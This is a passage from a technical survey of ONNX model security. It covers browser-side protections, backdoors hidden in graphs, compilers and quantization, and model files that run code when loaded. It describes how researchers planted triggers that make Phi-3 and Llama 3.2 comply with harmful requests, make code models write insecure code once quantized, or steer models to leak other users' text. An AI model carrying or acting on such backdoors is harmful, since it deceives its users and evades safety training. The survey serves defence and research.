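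#### Why protecting part of a network isn't enough

Because TEEs are slow, several teams proposed running only the sensitive part of a network in a TEE and the rest on the GPU. These designs assume that an attacker can learn little more from the exposed part than from the model's answers. InferONNX instead runs all parts of the model inside the TEE, one after another.

Zhang and colleagues tested five of these designs and found the assumption wrong. Their attacker knows that most developers start from a public model and train it further. The attacker downloads a public model with the same architecture, replaces its weights with the real ones wherever the design leaves them exposed, and keeps the public weights for the hidden part. A few questions to the real model then supply enough examples to train the combination. These are the results for ResNet18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10,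 a standard set of photographs in ten classes:

| What the TEE hides | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% |
| The last layer | 87.6% |
| The first four layers | 93.9% |
| The largest 1% of the weights | 89.9% |
| A random 20% of the layers | 92.6% |
| The ReLU layers, with the other weights scrambled | 91.6% |
| The whole network | 19.9% |

Across 12 combinations of model and data, attackers' copies of models protected by these designs were on average 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate as copies made when the TEE hid the whole model. Scrambling the exposed weights did worst, at 4.28, the same as no protection, because the attacker could compare the scrambled weights with the public model and recover 95% of them. This suggests that obfuscation in general may be weak protection for any model derived from a public one.

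Attackers could also learn about the training data from the exposed layers. When the TEE hid only the last layer of a ResNet18 trained on a harder set of photographs, an attacker could correctly tell 81% of the time whether a given photograph was in the training data, compared with 50% by guessing.

Hiding more of the network would help, but nobody can say in advance how much is enough. AlexNet, an older classifier, was tested with a TEE that hides the layers nearest the output. On two sets of photographs, the TEE had to cover all of the calculation before the attack did no better than it would against a fully hidden model, while on two other sets covering 39% of the calculation was enough.

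Training on private data changes weights throughout the network, so every layer contains something private. Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, separates the private part from the public part before training starts. It leaves a public model unchanged and trains small additional pieces, called slices, on the private data. Only the slices and some simple operations need to run in the TEE. With TEESlice, copies of ResNet18 reached 31.4%, and the average over all 12 combinations was 1.23 times the level for a fully hidden network. The protected models were as accurate as ordinary ones, with less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier designs.

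TEESlice only helps developers who plan for it before training, because it can't separate the weights of a model already trained in the usual way. The tests covered only small image classifiers that return a label without probabilities, and they didn't include side-channel attacks.

### Keeping some layers on a server

A developer can hide part of a network without special hardware by keeping it on a server. Every array in an ONNX graph has a name, so the developer can cut the graph at a chosen array and save the two parts as separate models. The browser runs the first part and sends the resulting array to the server, which runs the second part and returns the answer.

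*Serdab* (2020) splits networks between two enclaves on different machines. It divides the total time into running the first part, encrypting its output, transmitting it, decrypting it and running the second part. Two enclaves were faster than one for four of five models, but only because each had less to fit into its small memory. A browser wouldn't normally get this speedup.

The intermediate array can be larger than the original input. A face photograph of 112 × 112 pixels with three colours is 37,632 bytes. If the first half of a network produced 16,384 numbers of four bytes each, the browser would have to send 65,536 bytes. Uploading them at 10 megabits a second would take about 50 milliseconds, plus the round-trip time to the server.

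That is acceptable for one photograph, but a language model would have to wait for the server once per token. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the model can't produce more than 20 tokens a second, however fast both computers are, and a 300-token reply would include 15 seconds of waiting. The page also stops working offline.

Users lose some privacy too. The server receives the face recogniser's intermediate numbers instead of the photograph, but those numbers are computed to tell people apart, so they may well be enough to identify someone. Moving the cut closer to the output makes the numbers resemble the photograph less, but it also gives the visitor more of the model.

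Zhang and colleagues' results are discouraging here too, because their attacker would see the same exposed weights and answers if the hidden layers were on a server. The server can limit requests, but their attacker sent fewer than 1% as many as there were training examples. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, that is fewer than 500 requests, which many services would allow an ordinary user.

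The safest way to split a model is probably to give the browser an unmodified public model and keep every privately trained layer on the server. The visitor then receives only what they could have downloaded elsewhere. This can make the model less accurate, because private training no longer adjusts the early layers. Zhang and colleagues left one earlier design out of their tests because it lowered accuracy significantly.

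### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with numbers it can't read. Textbook RSA, a simple form of a well-known cipher, can do this for multiplication. To encrypt a number in a toy version, cube it, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. This turns 2 into 8 and 4 into 31. Someone who sees only the encrypted numbers can multiply them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. And 17 is what 8 becomes when encrypted, since 8³ = 512 = 15 × 33 + 17. They have multiplied 2 by 4 without knowing any of the three numbers. (A key this small protects nothing.)

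A neural network needs addition as well, and fully homomorphic encryption supports both. Its security depends on adding a little random noise to each encrypted number. The noise grows with every calculation, especially multiplication, and if it grows too much, the answer becomes unreadable. A step called bootstrapping reduces the noise but is very slow.

Nocker, Drexel and colleagues (2023) built *HE-MAN*, a tool that runs ONNX models on encrypted data. The model's owner first runs sample data through the model to choose suitable encryption settings. The user creates a secret key and a second key that allows calculations on encrypted data but can't decrypt it. The user then encrypts the input and sends it to the owner with the second key. The owner runs the model on the encrypted input and returns an encrypted answer, which only the user can decrypt.

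HE-MAN keeps the model on the owner's server, so it isn't a way to protect a model on the user's device. It still gives users the main benefit of local execution, which is that nobody else sees their data. Sending the user encrypted weights would still require a server, because the answer would come out encrypted and the owner would have to decrypt it.

Nocker and colleagues tested two encryption libraries on an eight-core desktop processor. The times are for one input:

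| Network | Weights | Unencrypted accuracy | With Concrete | With TenSEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets (handwritten digits) | 52,722 | 97.5% | 96.8%, 112 s | 92.4%, 8 s |
| LeNet-5 (handwritten digits) | 61,706 | 99.1% | 98.4%, 1,672 s | 78.9%, 236 s |
| Last part of MobileFaceNets (faces) | 56,960 | 99.0% | 97.0%, 68 s | 97.2%, 196 s |

All three models have fewer weights than the single layer of 78,500 numbers in the TensorFlow example at the start. With Concrete, LeNet-5 took almost 28 minutes to classify one digit. TenSEAL was seven times faster but got about one digit in five wrong. More accurate settings would have taken longer. TenSEAL can only add and multiply, so HE-MAN has to replace ReLU with a curve that roughly follows it.

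The full face recogniser was too complicated to run this way, so Nocker and colleagues had the user's computer run the first part unencrypted and encrypt only what it sent to the owner. This solves the privacy problem of split execution, but the user again receives part of the model.

Encryption also makes the data much larger. For one digit, the two computers exchanged 8 MB with Concrete and 2 MB with TenSEAL, not counting the keys. Protocols in which both computers share the calculation are faster but exchange even more data. Nocker and colleagues report that Cheetah, one such protocol, ran the much larger ResNet50 in 80 seconds with 2.3 GB of traffic. Newer protocols can run a small image network in a few seconds but still exchange hundreds of megabytes. In their 2024 survey, Nayan and colleagues judged homomorphic encryption far from practical for real applications, and that still seems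 right for anything the size of a language model.

HE-MAN also assumes that both sides follow the procedure honestly, and it includes no defence against a user who copies the model by querying it many times. It is a command-line tool, but a web page would only need to create the keys, encrypt and decrypt, and a developer could compile code for those steps to WebAssembly.

### Watermarks

A watermark lets a model's owner show later that a suspicious model is a copy, but it doesn't prevent copying. The usual kind is a backdoor that the owner plants. For example, the owner might train a traffic-sign reader to answer "go straight" whenever a stop sign has a particular small square in one corner. An independently trained model would be unlikely to do this, so the owner can test a competitor's app by showing it such pictures, without access to its weights.

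Owners normally add the watermark during training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues wanted app stores to be able to mark developers' finished models. This is harder because TensorFlow Lite models are "read-only" (Google's tools can't edit them) and "inference-only" (the models don't supply gradients).

The format's public schema describes how its files arrange their data. THEMIS gets around the first restriction by using this schema to generate code that reads every part of a model into editable objects and writes them back as a valid file. This step is mostly unnecessary for ONNX files, since the standard tools can already edit them.

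To do without gradients, THEMIS changes only the layer that produces the final scores. That layer calculates

scores = inputs × W + b

where "inputs" are the numbers arriving from the previous layer. THEMIS runs pictures with the trigger through the model and records both the inputs and the scores. Suppose one picture scores 5 for "stop" and 3 for "go straight". THEMIS swaps the two, so that "go straight" has the 5, and then calculates the weights that would have produced the swapped scores:

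new W = inputs⁺ × (swapped scores − b)

Here inputs⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for division that works on any grid of numbers and gives the best-fitting answer in one calculation. If the app store has no suitable pictures, THEMIS makes some from a public collection of AI-generated images and labels them with the model itself.

The tool successfully marked 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81.14%), meaning that the app still ran and responded to the trigger. It failed when an app would not run after modification or when the tool couldn't extract an encrypted model. In separate tests on three networks and four sets of pictures, the results depended on how much of the original data was available. With plenty of it, the marked models gave the watermark answer to 93% to 99% of trigger pictures, and their ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With none, the watermark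 still worked more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 12.8 points.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues treat a model as stolen if it gives the watermark answer to at least 40% of trigger pictures. They chose this threshold after comparing 100 marked and 100 unmarked models. If an unmarked model gave that answer to one picture in ten, independently each time, its chance of reaching 40 out of 100 would be less than one in 100 trillion. The answers aren't really independent, because the pictures all contain the same trigger, but a false accusation still looks unlikely.

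The THEMIS researchers also tested whether a thief could get rid of the watermark by training a new model on the marked model's answers. After three such attacks, the new models still gave the watermark answer 82.6% to 93.7% of the time. This is a strong result, but the researchers didn't test fine-tuning or pruning (removing less important weights), which can also damage watermarks. They argue that the models' read-only, inference-only format prevents both. This is hard to accept because THEMIS itself makes such models editable, and REOM, by Zhou, Gao and colleagues, can make most of them trainable.

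Watermarks require no browser support because they are part of the weights. A web developer who adds one before publishing has the original training data and gradients, and so doesn't need most of THEMIS's workarounds. But the developer still has to find the stolen copy and persuade a court or a hosting company to act. The watermark is also a deliberate fault that makes the model give a wrong answer when the input contains a trigger. In one demonstration, Huang, Zhang and colleagues made a skin-cancer app label a melanoma as a harmless vascular lesion when the trigger was present. A developer should choose a trigger that won't turn up by accident and a wrong answer that can't hurt anyone.

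### The defences compared

| Defence | What it protects | Measured cost | Available to a web page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file | The model until the page decrypts it | Not measured in browsers | Yes |
| Obfuscation | The model's structure and original weights, but not against use of a copy | About 20% more storage, almost no extra time | Only with a custom runtime |
| Whole model in a TEE | Weights, apart from side channels and what answers reveal | Up to 3.65 times slower on a CPU, before loading; up to 50 times slower than on a GPU | No |
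| Part of a model in a TEE | Very little, unless the developer separates private weights before training | Less than for a whole model, but varies by design | No |
| Some layers on a server | The hidden layers, though exposed ones help a thief copy them | A network round trip per answer, or per token | Yes |
| Homomorphic encryption | The user's input, and the model because it stays on a server | 8 to 1,672 seconds per input for tiny networks | Possible, with the model on a server |
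| Watermark | Evidence of ownership after a theft | From under 1 to 12.8 points of accuracy | Yes |

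## From 2022: hidden behaviour planted in a model's graph or during conversion

Most research on backdoors has looked at those in a model's weights. An attacker can plant such a backdoor by adding mislabelled pictures, each containing a trigger, to the training data, much as an owner plants a watermark. A developer can then search the weights for the backdoor or try to train it away.

An attacker can also hide behaviour in a portable model's graph or in the tool that converts it. Take the small network y = ReLU(Wx + b), with six learned numbers and three nodes. An attacker could leave all six numbers unchanged and add nodes that detect a trigger in x and replace y when it appears. Someone who compared only the weights with the original's would find no difference. The attacker could instead leave the whole file unchanged and tamper with the program that converts or compiles it. Even someone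 who read every node and weight in the source model would then find nothing wrong, because the program adds the harmful behaviour only when it runs.

### Backdoors that survive retraining

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, put a backdoor into the graph of an image classifier. The backdoor was an extra part of the graph that separately connected the original picture to a late layer, using fixed operations instead of learned weights. When the trigger, a checkerboard of 3 × 3 pixels, appeared in the corner of the picture, the backdoor swamped the late layer with large numbers, and the model could no longer classify the picture.

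The researchers compared this with two backdoors in the weights, using photographs in ten classes:

| Backdoor | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned training data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Weights edited by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Extra operations in the graph | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Guessing would give 10%, so all three attacks work on someone who uses the model as it comes. The researchers then took a classifier for German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data, and the one from poisoned data slowly faded, but the backdoor in the graph remained. Next, they discarded all the weights and trained the networks to recognise faces. This removed both weight backdoors, but the checkerboard still cut the accuracy of the network with the graph backdoor about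 eightfold, to the level of chance.

This matters most to developers who copy a stranger's published network design and train it on their own data. They may believe that copying the design carries no risk. The attack could make a model give a wrong answer, but the attacker could not choose which one, and the researchers tested it only on image classifiers.

Attackers can also edit the graphs of language models. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) changed the ONNX graphs of Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 so that a secret phrase would make the models comply with harmful requests. With the phrase, the models complied with 62% and 70% of harmful test prompts respectively, up from 0%. The change increased running time by 1.2%.

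### How one person's request can leak into another's

In these examples the trigger affects only the answer to the request that contains it. Working with ONNX files, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind showed that an edited graph can also expose other people's data (*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, 2025).

The attack uses batching. A busy server usually runs several requests through the model together, because a GPU handles one large array faster than many small ones. If each request is a row of 1,000 numbers, the server can stack eight requests into an 8 × 1,000 array, run the graph once, and return each row of the result to whoever sent that request.

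This is safe only if each row of the output depends on nothing but the matching row of the input. Ordinary layers meet that condition because they apply the same weights to every row separately. But the ONNX format doesn't require it, and a backdoor can break it with only a handful of standard operators that copy numbers from one row to another.

The attacker has to get the altered file onto the server, perhaps by uploading it to a model-sharing site, and then send a request containing the trigger. The attack works even if the server's own software has no bugs or malicious code. Running the model in a trusted execution environment wouldn't prevent it, because the copying happens inside the protected memory and the stolen text leaves as an ordinary answer.

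Küchler and colleagues describe three uses of such a backdoor. The attacker can receive the answer meant for someone else, or replace that answer with their own. Both work every time because the graph copies numbers to the wrong row, but neither reveals the other person's question. The third use, steering, can reveal the question by shifting the numbers inside the model in a direction that makes some behaviour more likely, such as repeating the question before answering it.

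Steering doesn't always work, so the researchers measured how often it did on three language models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They tested several places in each network with 100 texts. At the best place, the models repeated the user's text 88%, 100% and 99% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% without the backdoor. At the worst place, one model did so only 7% of the time. The best results matter most, because an attacker can try every layer before publishing the file. Steering could also make all three models refuse harmless requests or threaten to report the user in at least 99% of cases.

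An attacker can't choose whose requests share a batch with theirs, so it is hard to target a particular person, but they could still collect data from any requests that do. A web page that runs the model on the visitor's own device is safe from this attack because nobody else's requests are in the batch. The attack threatens companies that download an ONNX file and use it to serve many customers.

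#### Proving that requests stay apart

The same researchers wrote a defence, the Batch Isolation Checker. It tries to prove that no request can affect another, whatever the users send, and doesn't look for suspicious nodes.

The checker labels every number in the input with its owner, using 1 for user 1 and 2 for user 2. Weights belong to no user, so they get a neutral label. The checker then follows the graph from input to output and works out the labels of each result. An operator such as ReLU, which treats each number separately, leaves the labels as they are. Addition and matrix multiplication combine the labels of the numbers they use. An operator that rearranges an array moves the labels along with the numbers. The requests are isolated if every number in each user's answer ends up with only that user's label.

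A complete list of owners for every number would take up too much memory. Küchler and colleagues avoid this by storing only the smallest and the largest label, and combining two such pairs like this:

(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

User 1's numbers start as (1, 1) and user 3's as (3, 3). Weights start as (∞, −∞), which leaves any other pair unchanged when the two are combined. Multiplying one of user 1's numbers by a weight therefore gives (1, 1), so no users' data has mixed. Adding one of user 1's numbers to one of user 3's gives (1, 3), and the two different labels mean that data has mixed. The pair doesn't show whether user 2's data was also involved, but the checker only has to detect mixing.

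The smallest label can only go down and the largest can only go up, so no later operation can turn (1, 3) back into (1, 1). An attacker therefore can't hide a leak by passing the mixed numbers through more nodes.

The checker can raise false alarms. Suppose a graph subtracts one of user 2's numbers from itself and adds the difference to one of user 1's numbers. The difference is always zero, so nothing leaks, but the sum is still labelled (1, 2). A failure therefore only means that someone should look more closely, although a pass does prove that nothing leaks.

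The proof holds only for one fixed set of array sizes. An attacker could build a backdoor that works only at another size, so a company has to check every size it will use. The proof also assumes that the runtime executes the graph faithfully and that the server handles batches correctly. It doesn't cover timing leaks, and the checker can't analyze graphs in which an array's size depends on the data.

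#### A scan of 1,680 public files

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a large collection on Hugging Face. They took 1,680 files from 519 repositories, about a terabyte in all:

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved isolated | 361 | 21% |
| Leak between requests | 269 | 16% |
| No verdict | 1,050 | 63% |

The tool could give a verdict only on files that passed ONNX's own model checker, used batching, had array sizes that the researchers could fix in advance, and contained only operators for which the tool has rules. The missing verdicts therefore reflect the method's limits and are not evidence for or against those models. Even the most complex models took less than half an hour to analyse on ordinary processors, so time was not an obstacle.

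The 269 leaks seem to be accidents. The researchers traced them to one standard operator, DynamicQuantizeLinear, which quantizes the numbers passing through the network while it runs. It sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole array, including other people's rows.

Suppose user 1's values run from 0 to 2.55. With eight bits, the scale is 2.55 / 255 = 0.01, so the operator stores 0.34 as 34, which decodes to 0.34. If user 2's values in the same batch go up to 25.5, the scale becomes 0.1, and the operator stores user 1's 0.34 as 3, which decodes to 0.3. User 2's input may therefore change user 1's answer slightly.

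In principle, user 1 could send the same request repeatedly and learn from changes in the output how large the numbers in other people's requests were. This would reveal much less than their text, and Küchler and colleagues consider the leak potentially difficult to exploit. The effect on testing may matter more in practice, because a developer who evaluates such a model one request at a time isn't testing quite the same function that users get at busy times. Choosing the scale in advance, or separately for each row, would remove both problems.

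Quantization can cause these leaks by accident, and earlier research had found similar accidental leaks in some mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and this routing can let requests in the same batch influence one another.

### Backdoors that the conversion tool adds

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used program that compiles neural networks into machine code, so that it inserted a backdoor during compilation. The training data, weights and source graph all stayed clean. Retraining doesn't remove the backdoor, because the modified compiler inserts it again when the developer compiles the new model. In one demonstration, a filter for harmful text stopped flagging a violent passage once the trigger was added. The attack worked every time, and the models' answers to inputs without the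 trigger didn't change.

Testing is very unlikely to find this backdoor by accident. The text trigger was a particular pattern of gaps between repetitions of a common word. With seven gaps of one to nine words each, the number of possible patterns is

9⁷ ≈ 4.8 million, or about 22 bits

The researchers searched all of Wikipedia for their pattern and found no match. The image trigger had 300 bits, and nobody could try all 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

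That leaves the compiled code. The researchers examined an infected copy of BERT, a well-known language model, with a tool that turns machine code back into something readable. The backdoor added about 600 lines to a program of several tens of thousands of lines. They could find it because they knew what to look for, and they consider the task intractable in general for anyone who doesn't.

A victim could download a model that someone else has compiled, or install a compiler distributed without its source code. An attacker could also contribute useful code, such as support for a new chip, to an open-source compiler and hide the backdoor in that code. Clifford and colleagues demonstrated the attack only in TVM but argue that it would work in any compiler. ONNX Runtime does a similar job to a compiler, and websites often serve visitors a prebuilt copy of it.

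A malicious tool can also leak information. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on the researchers wrote for the version of ONNX Runtime that trains models. The add-on records the developer's training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and hides them in the finished model's weights. When the developer publishes the model, an accomplice can download it and read the settings, which may have taken weeks of GPU time to find. The exported graph looked normal in the viewer Netron, and the malware scanners that the researchers tried did not flag the add-on.

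### When an honest tool activates the backdoor

An attacker doesn't need to control the conversion tool if they know what an honest one will do.

#### Quantization

Quantization rounds weights, so many different models become the same quantized model. With a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of 100, every weight between 0.295 and 0.305 becomes 130. An attacker can move a weight anywhere in that range without affecting the quantized model. Each change is tiny, but language models have billions of weights, so an attacker can combine these changes to make a model that behaves well until it is quantized.

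*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with StarCoder-3b, an open model that writes code. At full precision, the altered version wrote secure code in 82.6% of tests, compared with 70.5% for the original. After 8-bit quantization, the altered version did so in only 2.8%. A user who compared the two models before quantizing would have picked the attacker's. Other altered models, once quantized, refused up to 39.1% of ordinary requests or mentioned McDonald's in up to 74.7% of their replies. The McDonald's attack also worked on a model that had received safety training.

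These experiments used simple rounding. GGUF, a popular file format for running language models on home computers, often uses a more elaborate method that searches for the scales with the least error, so the attacker can't calculate exactly how far each weight may move. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that an estimate is enough. They altered Llama 3.1-8B so that it wrote secure code in 100% of tests at full precision but in 11.3% to 44.4% after quantization, depending on which of nine GGUF data types the user chose. Volunteers often quantize other people's models and share the results, so an honest volunteer could spread the harmful version unknowingly.

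The attacker may not have to publish a whole model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker supplies only an adapter, a small file of extra weights for a model the victim already trusts, and doesn't know how the victim will quantize it.

Neither of the two studies by Egashira's group tested ONNX Runtime's quantizer, but the attack would probably work on it too, because it also rounds weights to evenly spaced steps.

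This kind of backdoor is fairly easy to catch. Quantization is the only trigger, so the bad behaviour shows up with ordinary prompts, and a developer who evaluates the quantized model will see it. The 2024 study recommends this evaluation and notes that model-sharing platforms did not do it.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them also helps, because it pushes many of them out of the ranges the attacker relied on. These are the results for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, after 8-bit quantization:

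| Size of the noise | Secure code | Score on a coding test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

The right amount removes the attack without visibly harming the model, but a tenth of that barely helps and ten times as much ruins the model. The right amount also differs between models. For Llama 3.1-8B, Egashira and colleagues found that 0.0001 was enough and that 0.001 already did noticeable harm.

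#### Optimization

Some attacks need only the rounding differences that appear when a runtime optimizes a graph. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, studied the official versions of PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime. On ordinary models, these tools changed the outputs by about a millionth at most and didn't change the predicted label for any of the 100 test inputs.

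An attacker who controls the weights can make such a difference change the model's output. ReLU turns −0.000001 into 0 but leaves 0.000001 unchanged. If a number inside the network is that close to zero, rounding determines which side it falls on, and later layers can magnify the result. Chen and colleagues built image classifiers in which this happened only when the picture contained a trigger. Before optimization, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors rated the models about as normal as clean ones. After ONNX Runtime optimized the models, the trigger worked 96.9% to 100% of the time.

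The researchers also made a model whose trigger was specific to one setup. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but about 11% of the time, roughly chance, in five other combinations of compiler and hardware. This is another reason for developers to test on more than one kind of hardware.

Further training weakened these backdoors but did not fully remove them. In one classifier, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 24%, compared with the 10% a clean model would have scored.

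Chen and colleagues also report "natural triggers" in 31 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, though nobody had tampered with these models. They searched for pictures on which a model's top two labels were almost tied, so a difference in the last digits of the scores was enough to change the top label. The remaining patterns were large, and the test used only PyTorch's compiler. The result doesn't show that popular models contain hidden behaviour.

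Language models are also vulnerable to deliberate attacks of this type. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, altered seven of them so that a trigger word worked only after optimization. The attack's average success rate ranged from 61.7% to 95.4%, depending on the kind of optimization. The tasks were simple choices between two answers, such as whether a treatment was safe. ONNX Runtime was not among the main systems tested. The strongest of three defences cut the success rate to 2% or less.

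### What each check can find

#### Comparing graphs

Schulz and colleagues recommend fingerprinting the whole graph and comparing the result with a public register of trusted fingerprints. This would catch nodes added after the model's release. But if the original publisher planted the backdoor, the fingerprints will match. A structural comparison also misses attacks that change only the weights, including those that quantization activates.

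False alarms are also likely, because optimizers merge and remove nodes, and two versions of an exporter may produce different graphs from the same model. A developer should therefore compare files before optimization, or export the trusted source again with the same tools and compare the result.

Without an original to compare it with, a reviewer has to judge whether a graph looks suspicious. The checkerboard backdoor needed a path from the raw image to a late layer, which is unusual in a simple classifier. Such a path would be harder to notice in a large language model with thousands of nodes, or in a network that a program designed.

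#### Scanners

Malware scanners mostly recognise harmful programs that have been described before. Rahaman and colleagues say their scans found nothing because the public rules didn't cover add-ons of this kind. Specialised backdoor detectors probe the model itself, but they can miss a backdoor that is still dormant when they run. They may be difficult to run after compilation, because compiled models often lack the information the detectors need.

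It is also hard to know how well any scanner detects graph backdoors. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) found no mainstream benchmark in which experts had marked the harmful parts of the graphs. Without one, a buyer can't tell how many backdoors a product misses, so a clean report is only weak evidence that a model has none.

#### Information-flow proofs

The Batch Isolation Checker gives a much stronger guarantee than a scanner because its proof covers every possible input, including triggers nobody has thought of. But it proves only that requests in the same batch can't affect each other. A model with a secret phrase that switches off its refusals would still pass, because the phrase affects only the person who typed it. The checkerboard backdoor would pass for the same reason. The proof also doesn't cover a backdoor that a compiler adds later, because the checker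 analyzes the graph before compilation.

#### Testing the finished model

Developers should evaluate the final file because conversion can introduce accidental errors. This is also the best check for misbehaviour that needs no trigger in the input, but it will find a secret trigger phrase only by luck. Clifford and colleagues suggest running the model twice on each input, once with a little noise added. If the noise destroys a trigger, the two answers may be completely different. Running the model twice doubles the computation needed for inference, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

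None of these checks covers all three hiding places, so it also matters where the file came from. A signature helps establish that, but it can't show that the signer's own tools were clean. Küchler and colleagues think the main risk comes from third parties who convert models to ONNX and upload them again. A developer can avoid that risk by downloading the model from its original publisher and exporting and quantizing it themselves with official tools. They still have to trust the publisher and the makers of those tools.

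## From 2024: model files that attack the computer that opens them

A backdoor does damage through a model's answers, but a malicious file can do damage earlier, by attacking the program that opens it. ONNX has a good reputation for security, mostly deserved because the format limits what a file can express. The developers of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, call it the "most secure solution" for saving their models, and they warn that pickle, the traditional method, can run code when a file is loaded. However, the programs that read ONNX files have had repeated flaws.

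### Pickle, safetensors and ONNX

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. According to Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024), a small virtual machine inside Python carries out the instructions, which can create objects of any class. An attacker can therefore make a file that runs a program of their choice as soon as someone loads it. The program runs with that person's account permissions and could steal files, or alter the model in memory and harm the people who use it later.

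Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores only arrays of numbers and their names. Users have to get the code that defines the network separately, and if it comes from the same untrusted source, it can still attack their computer. The software that loads models can also have flaws. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in Hugging Face's Diffusers library that let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (CERT/CC, 2026) describes a milder flaw, in which the library copied a repository's Python files to the user's disk before asking for consent but waited for consent before running them.

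An ONNX file includes the network's structure, so users need no code from the model's author unless the model has custom operators. The standard operators take arrays and produce arrays, and none of them starts a program or contacts a server. If the runtime has no bugs, the worst a hostile graph can do to the computer is use up its processing time and memory. Unlike a malware scan, this protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

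The protection comes from which operators the format includes, not from storing the model as a graph. TensorFlow's SavedModel format also stores a model as a graph and weights, but TensorFlow's developers warn users not to load untrusted models. In *My Model is Malware to You*, Zhu and colleagues showed why by using TensorFlow's own operations to access files and send network messages while a model ran.

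| Format | Contents | Runs code on loading by design? | What else the user may need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Yes | The model's Python code |
| Safetensors | Arrays of numbers | No | The model's code |
| ONNX | Arrays and a graph of standard operators | No | Code for custom operators |

Converting a stranger's pickle file to ONNX doesn't protect the person who converts it, because they have to load the pickle first.

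### Data formats that can still run code

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether storing a model as data instead of code makes it safe to load. The paper examined how five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) save models, and how five hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub) distribute them. It then looked for flaws in the "safe mode" in Keras and in Skops, a library for scikit-learn models. Both were advertised as safe ways to load a complete model, and both describe the model in JSON, a plain text format for data.

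The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in each, that let an attacker run code when someone loaded a model. In Keras, the JSON description could name a Python function unrelated to neural networks, and Keras would accept it as a layer. Version 3.9 restricted models to a list of trusted modules, but the researchers got around this by using Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off. Safe mode also had no effect on files in an older Keras format, and Keras did not warn users. When the researchers reported this last flaw, Google's security team replied that it did not consider safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. The Keras developers fixed the flaw anyway, in version 3.11.3.

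Skops has users approve any unfamiliar types in a model before loading it. In two of the flaws, Skops checked one part of the description and acted on another, so users could be shown a harmless list for a dangerous model. In the third, a tool for writing a model's documentation switched without warning to a pickle-based loader if the file wasn't in the Skops format. Versions 0.12.0 and 0.13.0 fixed the three flaws.

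JSON can't run anything by itself, but Keras and Skops turned names in the JSON into working Python objects, so their safety depended on checking every name correctly. ONNX has a much smaller vocabulary, so there is less to check. Digregorio and colleagues therefore consider code execution through an ONNX model unlikely, but they didn't search ONNX's own software for flaws as they did with Keras and Skops.

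#### Scanners and misplaced trust

Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented scanning. Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded a demonstration of each one with the site's permission. The site labelled three of the six "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and one scan never finished. Both "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the site's four scanners supported. The site also gave the "Unsafe" label to two harmless Keras models that contained custom code.

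Scanners miss some malicious models and flag some harmless ones, so their totals are hard to interpret. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Some of those models were probably as harmless as the two Keras models. A separate study monitored the site for three months and found 91 malicious models, which is better evidence that real attacks occur.

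The researchers also surveyed people who work with machine learning, without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 62 who replied, 53 had loaded or shared models. These participants rated how comfortable they would feel running four short scripts, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Script | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
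| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, full pickle | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights only | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Safe mode does block some attacks, so some increase in comfort was reasonable. But only 4 of the 44 participants outside cybersecurity still worried about code execution with safe mode on, and the study had found three ways around it. The name "safe mode" may have contributed to the increase, because PyTorch's "weights only" option, which has a less reassuring name, raised comfort much less. Thirty-nine of the 53 participants said they would feel more comfortable if the model came from a hub with scanners. The survey was small, and the researchers recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

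### Paths that lead outside the model's folder

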